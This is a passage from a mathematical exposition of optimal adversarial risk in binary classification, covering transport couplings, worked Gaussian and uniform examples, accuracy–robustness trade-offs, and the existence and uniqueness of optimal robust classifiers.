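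The chains that Bhagoji and colleagues use to build potentials also determine, in general, which points every optimal classifier must lose. On a chain that starts at an unmatched point, every optimal classifier keeps the points of that point's class safe and loses those of the other class. In a matched pair that no such chain reaches, either point can be the one lost. Their proof constructs two optimal classifiers, one that keeps the class 0 point safe in every such pair and one that keeps the class 1 point safe.

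At ε = 3, the points 8 and 14 also conflict. This leaves R* unchanged but removes this choice. An optimal coupling can now match 8 with either 11 or 14, so each of those two points is unmatched in some optimal coupling, and every optimal classifier must lose 8.

### Coupling attacks and gradient attacks

Most attacks on neural networks start from a particular model. Bhagoji and colleagues, for instance, test their trained networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), taking at least ten gradient steps from a random point in the ball. PGD needs the model's gradients and one labelled input, while the coupling attack needs the distributions of both classes but no model.

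The two kinds of attack can therefore move the same input to different places. Suppose the six-point classifier has its threshold at 9.5 and the budget is 1.75. The coupling attack moves 8 and 11 to their midpoint, 9.5, where the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. The classifier also gets 1.5 wrong, so it makes two errors in total. An attacker who knows the threshold moves 8 up to 9.75 and 11 down to 9.25, which puts both on the wrong side. The true adversarial risk is therefore 1/2, while the coupling attack produces an error rate of only 1/3. The coupling attack guarantees an error rate of at least R* against every classifier, but a poor classifier's adversarial risk may be much higher.

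On real images, the coupling attack may do nothing. Bhagoji and colleagues compare images of cats and horses from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For these images, the bound for an ℓ∞ attacker is 0 up to a budget of about 0.2, so no pair is in conflict and the coupling attack leaves every image unchanged. Yet *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites a robustly trained model with an accuracy of 71% under attack at 8/255, or about 0.031. That model had to separate all ten classes, so the two figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that a network can be fooled at budgets far too small to bring images from different classes together. A gradient attack only has to cross the network's decision boundary, which may run close to an image even when every image of another class is far away.

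Even where conflicts exist, a coupling does not reliably identify the perturbation that fools a given network. One optimal coupling pairs 1.5 with 3 and moves both to 2.25, while another pairs 1.5 with 0 and moves both to 0.75. The cost c_ε does not distinguish between these pairings because it treats all distances up to 2ε alike. When two paired points move to the same location, the classifier determines which one is misclassified.

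In practice, a coupling computed on a dataset does not pair a new input with anything, so the attacker would have to estimate the coupling for the whole distribution. Dohmatob, citing Harel and Mannor, notes that the number of samples this requires can grow exponentially with the dimension.

### Can one train on the attacked data instead?

Adversarial training recomputes the attack as the model changes. Dohmatob concludes from his formulas that practitioners should instead attack the data first and then train normally on the result, because the lowest ordinary risk on optimally attacked data equals R*. People already use a similar method, adversarial data augmentation, to harden models against known attacks.

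But a classifier can attain one of these equal minimums without attaining the other. After the midpoint attack at ε = 1.75, class A is at 0, 2.25 and 9.5, and class B is at 2.25, 9.5 and 14. A classifier with its threshold at 1 makes two errors on these data, which is as few as possible, so normal training could select it. Against an attacker who responds to it, it misclassifies the points originally at 0, 3, 8 and 1.5. Its adversarial risk is therefore 2/3, which is worse than giving every input the same label. A threshold at 9 also makes two errors on the attacked data, but its adversarial risk is only 1/3.

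The attacked data cannot distinguish these classifiers because the classes are tied at 2.25 and 9.5, where four of the six attacked inputs lie. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves that every optimal classifier follows the majority class of the optimally attacked data wherever there is a majority. At a tie, either label gives the same ordinary risk.

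Frank proves that a classifier and an attack within the budget are both optimal exactly when two conditions hold: the classifier has the lowest possible ordinary risk on the attacked data, and no other attack within the budget would do more damage to that classifier. Normal training aims only at the first condition. The second fails for the midpoint attack when the threshold is at 1, because the attacker can then do much better.

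*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius r and the budget is 2r. Every classifier therefore has an ordinary risk of 1/2, which is also R*. But a classifier that gives one label to the centre and the other label everywhere else has an adversarial risk of 1, because the attacker can move any input onto the centre or off it.

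Frank and Niles-Weed designed the example to expose a weakness in adversarial training. In practice, adversarial training replaces the 0-1 loss with a smoother surrogate, often a convex function of the classifier's score. In their example, as the scores in a sequence of classifiers approach zero, the adversarial version of a convex surrogate approaches its minimum, but each classifier's adversarial risk remains 1. Recomputing the attack supplies the condition that Dohmatob's advice omits, but the learner can still fail if its loss barely penalises a wrong label when the score is near zero.

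## What do the exactly solved cases show about the best classifier?

Any coupling gives a lower bound on R*, and the adversarial risk of any classifier is an upper bound. If the two bounds agree, the coupling and the classifier are both optimal. Pydi and Jog solve several families of distributions by proposing a coupling and a region for the classifier, then checking that the bounds match. In their experience, the region is easy to guess but the coupling is hard to find.

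A simple balance at the boundary helps with the guess. Suppose a classifier on the number line assigns class 0 to everything left of a threshold t and class 1 to everything right of it. The attacker can push a class-0 input across the threshold if it starts above t − ε, and a class-1 input if it starts below t + ε. Moving t slightly to the right therefore rescues the class-0 inputs near t − ε and gives up the class-1 inputs near t + ε. At the best threshold the gain and the loss cancel:

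p₀(t − ε) = p₁(t + ε),

where p₀ and p₁ stand for the densities of the two classes. Without an attacker, both densities are taken at the same point. With an attacker, the two points are 2ε apart, so the best threshold can depend on the budget. The balance does not rule out a better classifier of some other shape, which is why the proof also needs a coupling.

### Two bell curves of equal width

Suppose class 0 follows a Gaussian distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and class 1 follows one with mean 1 and the same variance. By symmetry, the balance holds at t = 0 for every budget.

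Q(z) denotes the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds z. Under attack, the classifier misclassifies a class-0 input if the input lies above −ε, which is 1 − ε above the class mean. Class 1 is the mirror image, so the adversarial risk is Q(1 − ε). This is 0.159 without an attacker and 0.309 at ε = 0.5.

Proving that no classifier does better at ε = 0.5 requires a coupling with only 1 − 2 × 0.309, or about 0.383, of the mass in pairs more than 1 apart. The most natural coupling gives a lower bound of 0. It moves every class-0 input 2 units to the right, which turns one bell curve exactly into the other, but every pair is then 2 apart, so none is in conflict.

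Pydi and Jog shift class 0 by only 2ε, which here is 1. The shifted curve has its centre at 0 and overlaps the class-1 curve, centred at 1, in a share 0.617 of the mass. This share forms pairs exactly 1 apart, which the attacker can bring together. The remaining 0.383 can go anywhere there is room for it. The lower bound is then 0.617/2, or 0.309, which equals the classifier's risk. For means a distance Δ apart and a common standard deviation σ, the same argument gives

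R* = Q( (Δ/2 − ε)/σ ) for ε < Δ/2.

Each matched pair consists of a class-0 input at some x and a class-1 input at x + 1. The classifier loses the class-0 input if x is above −0.5 and the class-1 input if x is below −0.5. It therefore loses exactly one member of each pair, as an optimal classifier must.

From ε = 1 onwards, the attacker can cover the full shift of 2, so R* = 1/2 and a constant label is optimal. At ε = 1.5, the threshold at 0 does worse, with a risk of 0.691. Pydi and Jog point out that R* rises continuously to 1/2, but the best classifier switches abruptly from a threshold midway between the classes to a rule that ignores the input.

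### Two bell curves of different widths

The boundary did not move in that example because the classes were symmetric. In another example, both classes have mean 0, but the wide class has standard deviation 2 and the narrow class has standard deviation 1. Without an attacker, the best classifier assigns points between −1.36 and 1.36 to the narrow class and all other points to the wide class. Its error is 0.339.

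With ε = 0.5 and boundaries at −m and m, the narrow density at m − 0.5 must equal the wide density at m + 0.5. Taking logarithms turns this into a quadratic equation,

3m² − 5m + 0.75 = 8 ln 2,

whose positive root is m ≈ 2.35. The boundary has moved outwards by almost a full unit, twice the budget. At the old boundary, the narrow density half a unit inside was about 0.276, and the wide density half a unit outside was only 0.129. Moving the boundary outwards therefore rescued more than twice as much mass as it gave up.

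Under attack, the new classifier misclassifies 6.5% of the narrow class and 84.5% of the wide class, which gives a risk of 0.455. The old boundary would give a risk of 0.519, which is worse than random guessing.

Pydi and Jog use a coupling to prove that 0.455 is optimal. The coupling divides the line into five regions: a centre, two sides and two tails. At ε = 0.5 the regions are as follows.

| Region | Wide class | Narrow class | Mass in conflicting pairs |
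|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | within 0.23 of 0 (mass 0.091) | within 0.23 of 0 (mass 0.181) | 0.091, paired in place |
| Each side | from 0.23 to 2.85 (mass 0.377) | from 0.23 to 1.85 (mass 0.377) | 0.377, paired in order |
| Each tail | beyond 2.85 (mass 0.077) | beyond 1.85 (mass 0.032) | 0.032, paired at a distance of 1 |

Setting the inner edge of the sides at 0.23 makes the two masses on each side equal. Pairing them in order then never requires a distance above 1. In the tails, the wide density at x + 1 exceeds the narrow density at x, so every narrow input there can be paired with a wide input exactly 1 further out.

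The conflicting pairs contain 0.910 of the mass, so D_ε ≈ 0.090 and R* ≈ 0.455. The unmatched mass consists of wide inputs far out in the tails and narrow inputs near the centre, which the attacker cannot bring together.

Some of that mass remains at any budget, because the gap between corresponding quantiles of the two classes keeps growing in the tails. D_ε therefore never reaches 0, and guessing is never optimal. However, the advantage over guessing soon becomes negligible, since R* is already about 0.494 at ε = 1.

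The same construction works for Gaussians that differ in both mean and variance. The classifier still assigns an interval to the narrow class, but the interval's ends are no longer symmetric, and each must satisfy a separate balance condition.

### Many features and one attack vector

Real inputs have many features, and the attacker's norm affects which ones are worth using. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case in which classes 1 and 0 have mean vectors μ and −μ, respectively, and share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary individually and together. The attacker may add any vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ can be any norm.

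They consider an attacker who subtracts one fixed vector z from every class-1 input and adds it to every class-0 input. The classes remain Gaussian, but their means are now y and −y, where y = μ − z. How well anyone can tell them apart depends only on the length of y relative to the spread of the data,

‖y‖_Σ = √( yᵀ Σ⁻¹ y ).

The lowest possible error on the attacked data is Q(‖y‖_Σ), so the attacker wants this length to be as small as possible:

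minimise ‖y‖_Σ subject to y + z = μ and ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

This is a convex program, which standard software solves efficiently. If α is its minimum, then R* = Q(α). Shifting a whole class by a single vector gives only a lower bound for most distributions, but here the bound is exact.

The matching upper bound comes from linear classifiers, which label an input x by the sign of a weighted sum w·x. The attacker can lower this sum for a class-1 input by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, the largest value that w·z can take for a vector z of norm 1. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial risk of the classifier is therefore

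Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖\*) / √(wᵀ Σ w) ).

Convex duality guarantees that some weights make the fraction equal α. So no classifier, however complicated, beats the best linear one on this kind of data.

### Erasing weak features

For an ℓ∞ attacker and independent features with variance 1, the program has an explicit solution. The attacker moves each coordinate of μ towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if its absolute value is at most ε. A feature whose mean is moved to zero has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the class.

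Suppose μ has one coordinate equal to 1 and a hundred equal to 0.1. Each weak feature helps little on its own, but together they are as useful as the strong one. Without an attacker, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error of 0.159, as does one that uses only the weak features. Using all of them lowers the error to 0.079.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 erases all the weak features and lowers the strong one to 0.9. This gives the bound R* = Q(0.9), or 0.184. The best classifier uses only the strong feature, and its risk equals this bound.

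The next table compares the best classifiers for three budgets.

| Budget for which the rule is best | Weight of a weak feature relative to the strong one | Error without attack | Adversarial risk at 0.05 | Adversarial risk at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard rule) | 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.153 | 0.262 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.088 | 0.142 | 0.213 |
| 0.1 (robust rule) | 0 | 0.159 | 0.171 | 0.184 |

The standard rule loses accuracy under attack because the attacker can change all hundred weak features at once. Each change is small, but together they lower the weighted sum ten times as much as the change to the strong feature does.

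The attacker's first 0.1 of budget raises R* by 0.105. The next 0.1 raises it by only 0.028, because the attacker has already cancelled the weak features and has only the strong one left to attack. Bhagoji and colleagues describe this diminishing effect in general. As the budget grows, the attacker cancels more coordinates completely and gains nothing from further budget in them.

### Why accuracy and robustness conflict

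In this example, no classifier can have both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest adversarial risk. Without an attacker, one class is more probable than the other at almost every point, so any classifier with the lowest ordinary error, 0.079, must agree with the standard rule almost everywhere. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 0.262.

The same reasoning applies to the attacked data. Every optimal robust classifier follows the majority class there, and the majority depends only on the sign of the strong feature. So any classifier with an adversarial risk of 0.184 at a budget of 0.1 must have an ordinary error of 0.159. The conflict would remain with unlimited data and computing power, since the calculation assumes that μ is known exactly. (A learner who has to estimate μ from a few samples does worse still.)

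However, the conflict can be mild. In the table, the middle rule's ordinary error is less than 0.01 higher than the standard rule's, while its adversarial risk at 0.1 is almost 0.05 lower. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from moving from the middle rule to the robust rule.

Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between two norms, the one that limits the attacker and the one that describes the spread of the data. When the norms match, as with an ℓ2 attacker and independent features of equal variance, the best attack moves each class straight towards the other. The vector is z = εμ/‖μ‖, so y still points in the direction of μ, and the same classifier is optimal at every budget below the length of μ. (The paper prints z without the division by ‖μ‖, which is correct only if μ has length 1.)

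A stronger attacker can therefore create less of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the example, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.005 can make every change that the ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can make, and many more. R* rises from 0.184 to 0.341, but the standard rule now also minimizes adversarial risk, so there is no trade-off. The rule that uses only the strong feature would have an adversarial risk of 0.502 against this attacker.

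The trade-off can also arise without mismatched norms. The wide and narrow classes have only one feature, so the common norms all agree, but moving the boundary from 1.36 to 2.35 still raises the error without an attacker from 0.339 to 0.389. Bhagoji and colleagues' explanation applies to classes with the same covariance. When the classes differ in shape, the boundary may have to move even if the norms match.

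They also suggest that mismatched norms explain "non-robust features", patterns in real data that help a classifier on ordinary inputs but fail under attack. Ilyas and colleagues independently made a similar observation. The Gaussian example shows how such features can arise. Because pixels are neither independent nor Gaussian, it doesn't show how much of image classifiers' vulnerability these features explain.

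### Flat and triangular distributions

Pydi and Jog also solve the case in which each class is uniform on an interval. The best classifier extends the shorter interval by ε at both ends and assigns every input inside to that interval's class. Under attack, it never misclassifies an input from the shorter interval's class, and it misclassifies one from the longer interval's class exactly when the input lies within 2ε of the shorter interval. R* is therefore half the share of the longer interval's class that lies within 2ε of the shorter interval.

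Their theorem as printed gives R* as the whole share instead of half, and Pydi repeats the error in his thesis. The printed version cannot be right, because the share is 1 whenever the longer interval lies within 2ε of the shorter one, and R* never exceeds 1/2. Their proof shows that D_ε is 1 minus the share, so by the identity R* = ½ (1 − D_ε), R* is half the share.

For example, let one class be uniform on [−1, 1] and the other on [−3, 3], with ε = 0.5. Two thirds of the longer class lies between −2 and 2, so R* = 1/3. A coupling with three parts confirms this:

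- Between −0.5 and 0.5, all the mass of the longer class pairs in place with mass of the shorter class. This accounts for 1/6 of the mass.
- On the right, the shorter class between 0.5 and 1 pairs in order with the longer class between 0.5 and 2. This accounts for 1/4, and no pair is more than 1 apart.
- The left side mirrors the right and accounts for another 1/4.

The total is 2/3, as required. One of the maps in Pydi and Jog's written proof can move mass further than 2ε when one interval is much longer than the other. The coupling in their figure has the three-part form used here and avoids this problem.

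Without an attacker, the best classifier for these two classes puts its boundaries at −1 and 1 and has an error of 1/6. If it kept those boundaries against an attacker with ε = 0.5, it would misclassify half of each class and do no better than guessing.

Triangular distributions, whose density rises linearly to a peak and falls symmetrically, behave much like the Gaussians. Pydi and Jog solve the case of different widths and moderate budgets. If the narrower triangle lies well inside the wider one, the best classifier assigns an interval to the narrow class. If the triangles overlap only partly, a single threshold is best. If they are at least 2ε apart, R* is 0.

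Suppose two classes have triangular densities centred at 0, one extending 1 unit to each side and the other 2 units. With an attack of size ε = 0.25, the best boundary on each side moves from a distance of 0.67 to 1.08, which is outside the narrow class's range. The lowest achievable risk, R*, rises from 0.333 without an attacker to 0.458. Keeping the old boundary would give a risk of 0.523 under the same attack.

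### Why pairing in order can fail

In the six-point example, a monotone coupling, which pairs points from the two classes in order from left to right, was suboptimal at ε = 1.75. On the line, such a coupling is optimal for any cost that is a strictly convex function of the difference between points, such as the squared distance, but c_ε is not convex.

Among the solved cases, the monotone coupling does worst on Gaussians of equal width, where it matches no inputs until the budget reaches half the distance between the means. With the wide and narrow classes, it pairs every wide input x with x/2. At ε = 0.5, wide inputs more than 2 from the centre are too far from their partners to be matched, and these make up 0.317 of the wide class. The resulting lower bound on R* is 0.341, barely above the error without an attacker and well below the true value of 0.455.

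The monotone coupling fails because it pairs every point in order, including those that would be better left out of the ordering. Keeping the other points in order does no harm. For equally weighted points on a line, a simple sweep corrects this. It starts with the leftmost point of each class. If they are at most 2ε apart, it pairs them and moves on to the next point in both classes. Otherwise, it sets aside the one further left, since every remaining point of the other class is also more than 2ε away from it. When one class runs out, it pairs the leftover points in any way.

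The sweep finds as many conflicting pairs as possible. Suppose some best pairing matched the two leftmost points, a and b, with other partners, a with b′ and b with a′. Pairing a with b and a′ with b′ instead keeps both distances within 2ε, so the number of conflicting pairs stays the same. If only one of a and b was in a conflicting pair, pairing it with the other instead also leaves the number unchanged.

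In the six-point example at ε = 1.75, the sweep pairs 0 with 1.5, sets 3 aside, and pairs 8 with 11. These two pairs are the conflicting pairs of an optimal coupling. In the couplings for the Gaussian and uniform classes on the line, the mass in conflicting pairs also keeps its order, and only the leftover mass is matched out of order.

Images and points in a plane have no left-to-right order to sweep through. Pydi and Jog ask whether any general strategy works as broadly as the one for total variation. Pydi's 2022 thesis still treats these families one at a time.

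The construction that turns an attack into a coupling works for all distributions, but the coupling is optimal only when the attack is optimal. For Gaussians with the same covariance, the convex program gives an optimal attack. Bhagoji and colleagues translate each class by its attack vector and then pair overlapping mass at the same point, which gives an optimal coupling in any number of dimensions.

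## Does a best robust classifier exist, and does it matter who moves first?

In each of the solved cases, some classifier attains R*. Nothing so far guarantees this in general, because classifiers could approach R* without reaching it. The adversarial risk of some classifiers is also undefined, which is a more basic difficulty.

### Regions without a risk

Let S be the region that a classifier labels 1. The adversarial risk contains the term p₀(S^{⊕ε}), the share of class 0 within the adversary's budget ε of S. A probability distribution assigns values only to measurable sets, usually the Borel sets, which one can build from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. Pydi and Jog show that for every positive budget there is a Borel region whose expansion is not Borel, so this probability may be undefined.

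The remedy is to measure more sets. The expansion of a Borel set is a continuous image of a Borel set, and every probability distribution extends to such images in exactly one way. In ordinary d-dimensional space, Pydi and Jog even allow every Lebesgue measurable region. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) uses the universal σ-algebra, the collection of sets to which every such extended distribution assigns a probability. Expanding a set in this collection gives another set in it, so a proof can expand and contract regions repeatedly.

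Other definitions change the attacker instead:

- **Open balls.** The attacker may move an input by less than ε but not by exactly ε. The expansion is then a union of open balls, which is open and therefore measurable. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, make this choice.
- **Closed sets.** The expansion becomes the set of points whose distance from S is at most ε, which is always closed. This gives the attacker slightly too much. If S is the open interval from 0 to 1, the point −ε counts as within reach, although every point of S is more than ε away from it.
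- **Transport maps.** The attacker chooses a measurable function that moves each input by at most ε.
- **Markov kernels and W∞ balls.** The attacker may randomise. A Markov kernel gives each input a probability distribution over destinations, while a W∞ ball contains the class distributions that can result.

As explained earlier, W∞ balls give the same risk as the original definition. Pydi and Jog prove that transport maps also give the same risk for the 0-1 loss and any Borel region, so an attacker who knows a deterministic classifier gains nothing by randomising. The closed-set version agrees if both classes have densities, because the two expansions then differ only by a set of zero volume. Without densities, it can be badly wrong. In the example above, if all of class 0 sits at −ε, the closed-set version counts the whole class as errors, while the original definition counts none.

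A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Bhagoji and colleagues found a different technical gap in the submitted proof that R* = ½ (1 − D_ε). The proof assumed that some countable list of points includes at least one point from every set of positive probability. The set of points not on the list must then have probability zero, so all the data must lie on the list. This rules out every distribution with a density, including the Gaussians that the same paper solves. The reviewer added that the lower bound on the risk holds without this assumption. That is enough to find the optimal risk for the Gaussians, since a linear classifier attains the bound. The published proof replaces the assumption with the continuity condition on the sets N(x).

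### Classes of unequal frequency

Suppose that class 0 is T times as frequent as class 1, with T ≥ 1. Class 1 then makes up 1/(T + 1) of all inputs, and some of class 0 has to stay unpaired. Pydi and Jog let the transport plan choose which part of class 0 to use:

R* = 1/(T + 1) · [ 1 − min over q of D_ε(q, p₁) ],

where q is any probability distribution with q ≤ T p₀. The condition means that q takes no more mass from any place than class 0 has there, counted in units in which class 1 has mass 1. When T = 1, the only choice is q = p₀, and the earlier formula returns.

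In words, R* is the largest amount of class-1 mass that can pair with class-0 mass in conflict with it.

In the six-point example, suppose class A is twice as frequent as class B, so each class-A point has mass 2/9 and each class-B point has mass 1/9. At ε = 1.75, the points 1.5 and 11 can pair with class-A mass but 14 can't, so R* = 2/9. With equal frequencies, an optimal classifier could lose either 8 or 11, but now it has to lose 11 because 11 has half the mass of 8. At ε = 3, the point 8 has enough mass to pair with both 11 and 14, so R* reaches 1/3, and labelling everything as class A achieves the same risk. With equal frequencies, a constant label was not optimal until ε = 4.

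### The value of moving second

We can treat the problem as a game between a defender, who chooses a classifier to minimize errors, and an attacker, who tries to cause them. If the defender moves first, the attacker sees the classifier's region S and replaces the two classes with any distributions p₀′ and p₁′ within W∞ distance ε of them. The best the defender can do is R*. If the attacker moves first, the defender sees p₀′ and p₁′ and chooses the Bayes classifier for them.

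Whoever moves second has more information, so the attacker can't do better by going first. With equal frequencies the attacker does no worse either, because the midpoint attack secures an error of R* without any knowledge of the classifier. Pydi and Jog extend this result to any class frequencies:

R* = max over p₀′, p₁′ of the Bayes risk between p₀′ and p₁′.

(When class frequencies differ, the maximum may not be attained in some spaces and is then only a supremum.) So if the classifier is optimal, the attacker gains no advantage from knowing it.

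An equilibrium is a classifier and an attack such that neither side can gain by changing its own choice. In the six-point example with equal frequencies and ε = 1.75, the threshold at 9 and the midpoint attack form an equilibrium in which the classifier gets two of the six points wrong.

Pydi and Jog prove that in d-dimensional space, an equilibrium exists for any two distributions and any class frequencies. In other metric spaces with the midpoint property, the order of play still does not affect the value, but their theorem no longer guarantees an optimal classifier. If the class frequencies differ, it doesn't guarantee an optimal attack either. In every case, the classifier and attack can be chosen to come as close to equilibrium as one likes.

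Their proof in d dimensions starts from an inequality about expansions. For any two regions A and B,

p₀((A ∪ B)^{⊕ε}) + p₀((A ∩ B)^{⊕ε}) ≤ p₀(A^{⊕ε}) + p₀(B^{⊕ε}).

This holds because a point within ε of the union is within ε of A or of B, and a point within ε of the intersection is within ε of both. The same argument applies to the complements with p₁, so the adversarial risk also obeys the inequality. If A and B are both optimal, the right side is 2R*. Neither risk on the left can be below R*, so the union and the intersection must also be optimal. Bungert and colleagues show that a smallest and a largest optimal region exist, in a suitable sense.

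### What a classifier gains by randomising

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Their game has no equilibrium with a deterministic classifier, and some mixture of classifiers beats any deterministic one. But the attackers differ. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, describe the 2020 paper's attacker as regularised, meaning that its objective includes a penalty as well as the damage it does. Pydi and Jog also attribute the disagreement to a different notion of perturbation.

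With a hard budget and two classes, randomising cannot beat the best deterministic classifier. Suppose a soft classifier gives x the label 1 with probability u(x). The attacker moves a class-0 input to where u is highest within the budget, and a class-1 input to where u is lowest. Rounding u at a threshold t, as with the potentials earlier, gives a deterministic classifier that assigns label 1 wherever u(x) ≥ t. The soft classifier's adversarial risk is the average of these classifiers' risks over all t between 0 and 1, so at least one of them has risk no higher than the soft classifier's. Bungert and colleagues use this to replace the search for a region with a convex problem over functions u that has the same optimal value.

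An example from Meunier and colleagues shows the effect of the averaging. One class sits at 0, the other has half its mass at −1 and half at 1, and the budget is 1. One classifier assigns the second class only to points below −1/2, and another only to points above 1/2. Each has an adversarial risk of 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin flip lowers the risk to 3/4, because the attacker has to guess which way to push the inputs at 0.

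But the coin toss is a soft classifier with u = 1/2 outside the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 and u = 0 inside it. Thresholds up to 1/2 give a classifier with risk 1, and higher thresholds give the constant label of the first class, with risk 1/2. The average risk is 3/4, and the constant label has lower risk than the mixture.

Randomising does help when the constant label is not available, for instance when the learner must use one of the two original classifiers. Meunier and colleagues study the more general case where the classifiers come from a fixed family, such as neural networks of a given design. They prove that the value of the game does not depend on who moves first if both sides may randomise and the loss is bounded and satisfies a continuity condition. An optimal attack always exists in their game, but an optimal mixture of classifiers may not. A deterministic classifier is guaranteed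 to be as good as any soft one only when there are two classes.

### Proving that an optimal classifier exists

Without an attacker, choosing the better label at each point separately gives the best classifier. This fails under attack because the label at one point affects every input within ε of it. Awasthi and colleagues instead take a sequence of regions whose risks approach R*, extract a subsequence whose expansions converge everywhere except on a set of zero volume, and show that the limiting region has risk R*. Because the proof ignores a set of zero volume, they assume that at least one class has a density. Their theorem covers closed balls in any norm.

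The version that appeared at NeurIPS in 2021 lacked this assumption and left out some norms. It also contained an error about measurability in general metric spaces and another in a definition, which the extended version corrects. The existence theorem of Bungert and colleagues is for open balls. It holds in metric spaces that meet some technical conditions, and it covers finite datasets as well as densities. Frank cites later work in which an optimal classifier exists for closed norm balls without any assumption about densities. (For a finite dataset there is little to prove. The number of errors can take only finitely many values, so some classifier attains the smallest.)

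Awasthi and colleagues also show that some optimal classifier has a label-1 region made up entirely of balls of radius ε. Contracting an optimal classifier's label-1 region by ε and then expanding the result by ε removes the parts too thin to contain such a ball. Class-1 inputs that were safe before are still safe, and because the region is no larger, the attacker can push no more class-0 inputs into it than before. The risk therefore cannot rise, so the new classifier is also optimal. By the same argument, some optimal classifier has a label-0 region of this kind. On a line, if both classes have densities, Frank finds optimal classifiers in which both regions consist of intervals longer than 2ε.

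### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

Bungert and colleagues split the adversarial risk into two parts. An input is an error under attack either because the classifier gets it wrong anyway, or because the classifier gets it right but it lies within ε of the boundary. Therefore

adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε · Per_ε(S),

where Per_ε(S) is the probability of the second kind of input, divided by ε. For small budgets these inputs form a thin strip on each side of the boundary, class 0 on the outside and class 1 on the inside. The probability of a strip is roughly its width times the length of the boundary times the density there, so Per_ε(S) measures the length of the boundary and gives more weight to the parts where data are dense. It has this form at every budget, so the identity is exact.

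For the two Gaussians with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, the boundary is the single point 0. At ε = 0.5, the attack raises the risk from 0.159 to 0.309, so the penalty Per_ε is about 0.15/0.5 = 0.30. As ε shrinks to 0, the penalty tends to the density of the data at the boundary, about 0.24.

If the Bayes classifier is not unique, all versions have the same ordinary risk, but even a tiny adversarial budget gives a reason to prefer one over another. In *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, Bungert and Stinson (2022) show that, under certain conditions, the optimal robust classifiers converge to the Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted boundary as the budget ε tends to 0.

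The penalty also straightens curved boundaries. Suppose that two classes in the plane have densities that depend only on the distance from the origin, and that the classifier assigns label 1 to a disc of radius r. Enlarging the disc slightly rescues the class-1 inputs at distance r − ε from the origin and gives up the class-0 inputs at distance r + ε. The second ring is longer than the first, so the balance at the best radius is

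p₁(r − ε) · (r − ε) = p₀(r + ε) · (r + ε).

On a straight boundary the two densities would have to be equal. If r = 10ε, class 1 must be 11/9 times as dense on the inner ring as class 0 is on the outer one, or about 22% denser. The logarithm of this factor is close to 2ε/r, twice the budget times the curvature of the circle. Tightly curved parts of a boundary therefore need a larger difference in density. Pydi and Jog cite García Trillos and Murray, who use a mean curvature flow to describe how the optimal region changes with the budget. In such a flow, each part of a surface moves at a speed proportional to its curvature, so sharp bumps flatten first.

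The decision boundary has no curvature in one dimension, but the optimal classifier can still become simpler. Frank proves that neither the label-0 region nor the label-1 region ever breaks into more intervals as the budget grows. The proof assumes that the classes have densities, that the data fill an interval, and that both classes can occur almost everywhere in it.

She also finds conditions under which every boundary point of some optimal robust classifier lies within ε of a boundary point of the Bayes classifier. These conditions hold, for example, when the two classes together are spread evenly over an interval and their densities are continuous and cross only finitely often. If the two classifiers also have the same number M of intervals, the robust one's ordinary error exceeds the Bayes risk by at most 4εMK, where K is an upper bound on the densities weighted by class frequency. The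 boundary can move further in other cases. For the wide and narrow Gaussians, a budget of ε = 0.5 shifts it by almost one unit.

### When two optimal classifiers count as the same

Bayes classifiers that differ only on a set of probability zero have the same ordinary risk, but their adversarial risks can differ, so they cannot be treated as equivalent under attack. In the earlier example where both classes are uniform on the same ball, a constant label is optimal, but changing the label at the centre alone raises the adversarial risk from 1/2 to 1.

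Frank therefore proposes a stricter test. Two optimal regions A and B are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel region that contains A ∩ B and lies inside A ∪ B is also optimal. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal regions are equivalent in this sense. In the ball example, the two constant classifiers correspond to the empty region and the whole space. The region containing only the centre lies between them and is not optimal, so the two classifiers are not equivalent.

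If the classes have densities, the optimal classifier is unique exactly when all optimal classifiers have the same error rate on class 0 under attack, or equivalently, when some optimal attack leaves almost no ties between the classes. For two Gaussians of equal width, the midpoint attack creates many ties, but shifting every input by ε towards the other class is also optimal and creates a tie only at the midpoint between the means.

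To find every optimal classifier on a line, Frank solves the balance equations for possible boundary points, discards those that fail a second-derivative test, and compares the risks of the remaining candidates, including the constant labels. Her examples behave very differently:

| Classes | Positive budgets with a unique optimal classifier |
|---|---|
| Gaussians of equal width with means Δ apart | those below Δ/2 |
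| Wide and narrow Gaussians with the same mean | all |
| Densities (1 + x)/6 and (1 − x)/3 on [−1, 1], weighted by class frequency | all except about 0.225 |
| Inputs uniform on [−1, 1], with class 1 making up a quarter of those below 0 and three quarters of those above | none |

In the third example, the risk is (2/9)(1 + ε)² for the best threshold rule and 1/3 for the best constant label, so they tie only at ε = √(3/2) − 1. In the fourth example, every threshold between −ε and ε is optimal for budgets up to 1/3. At ε = 0.2, these thresholds all have an adversarial risk of 0.40, but their ordinary error ranges from 0.25 at the middle threshold to 0.30 at the outer ones. Choosing the middle threshold therefore gives optimal robustness in this example without losing accuracy.

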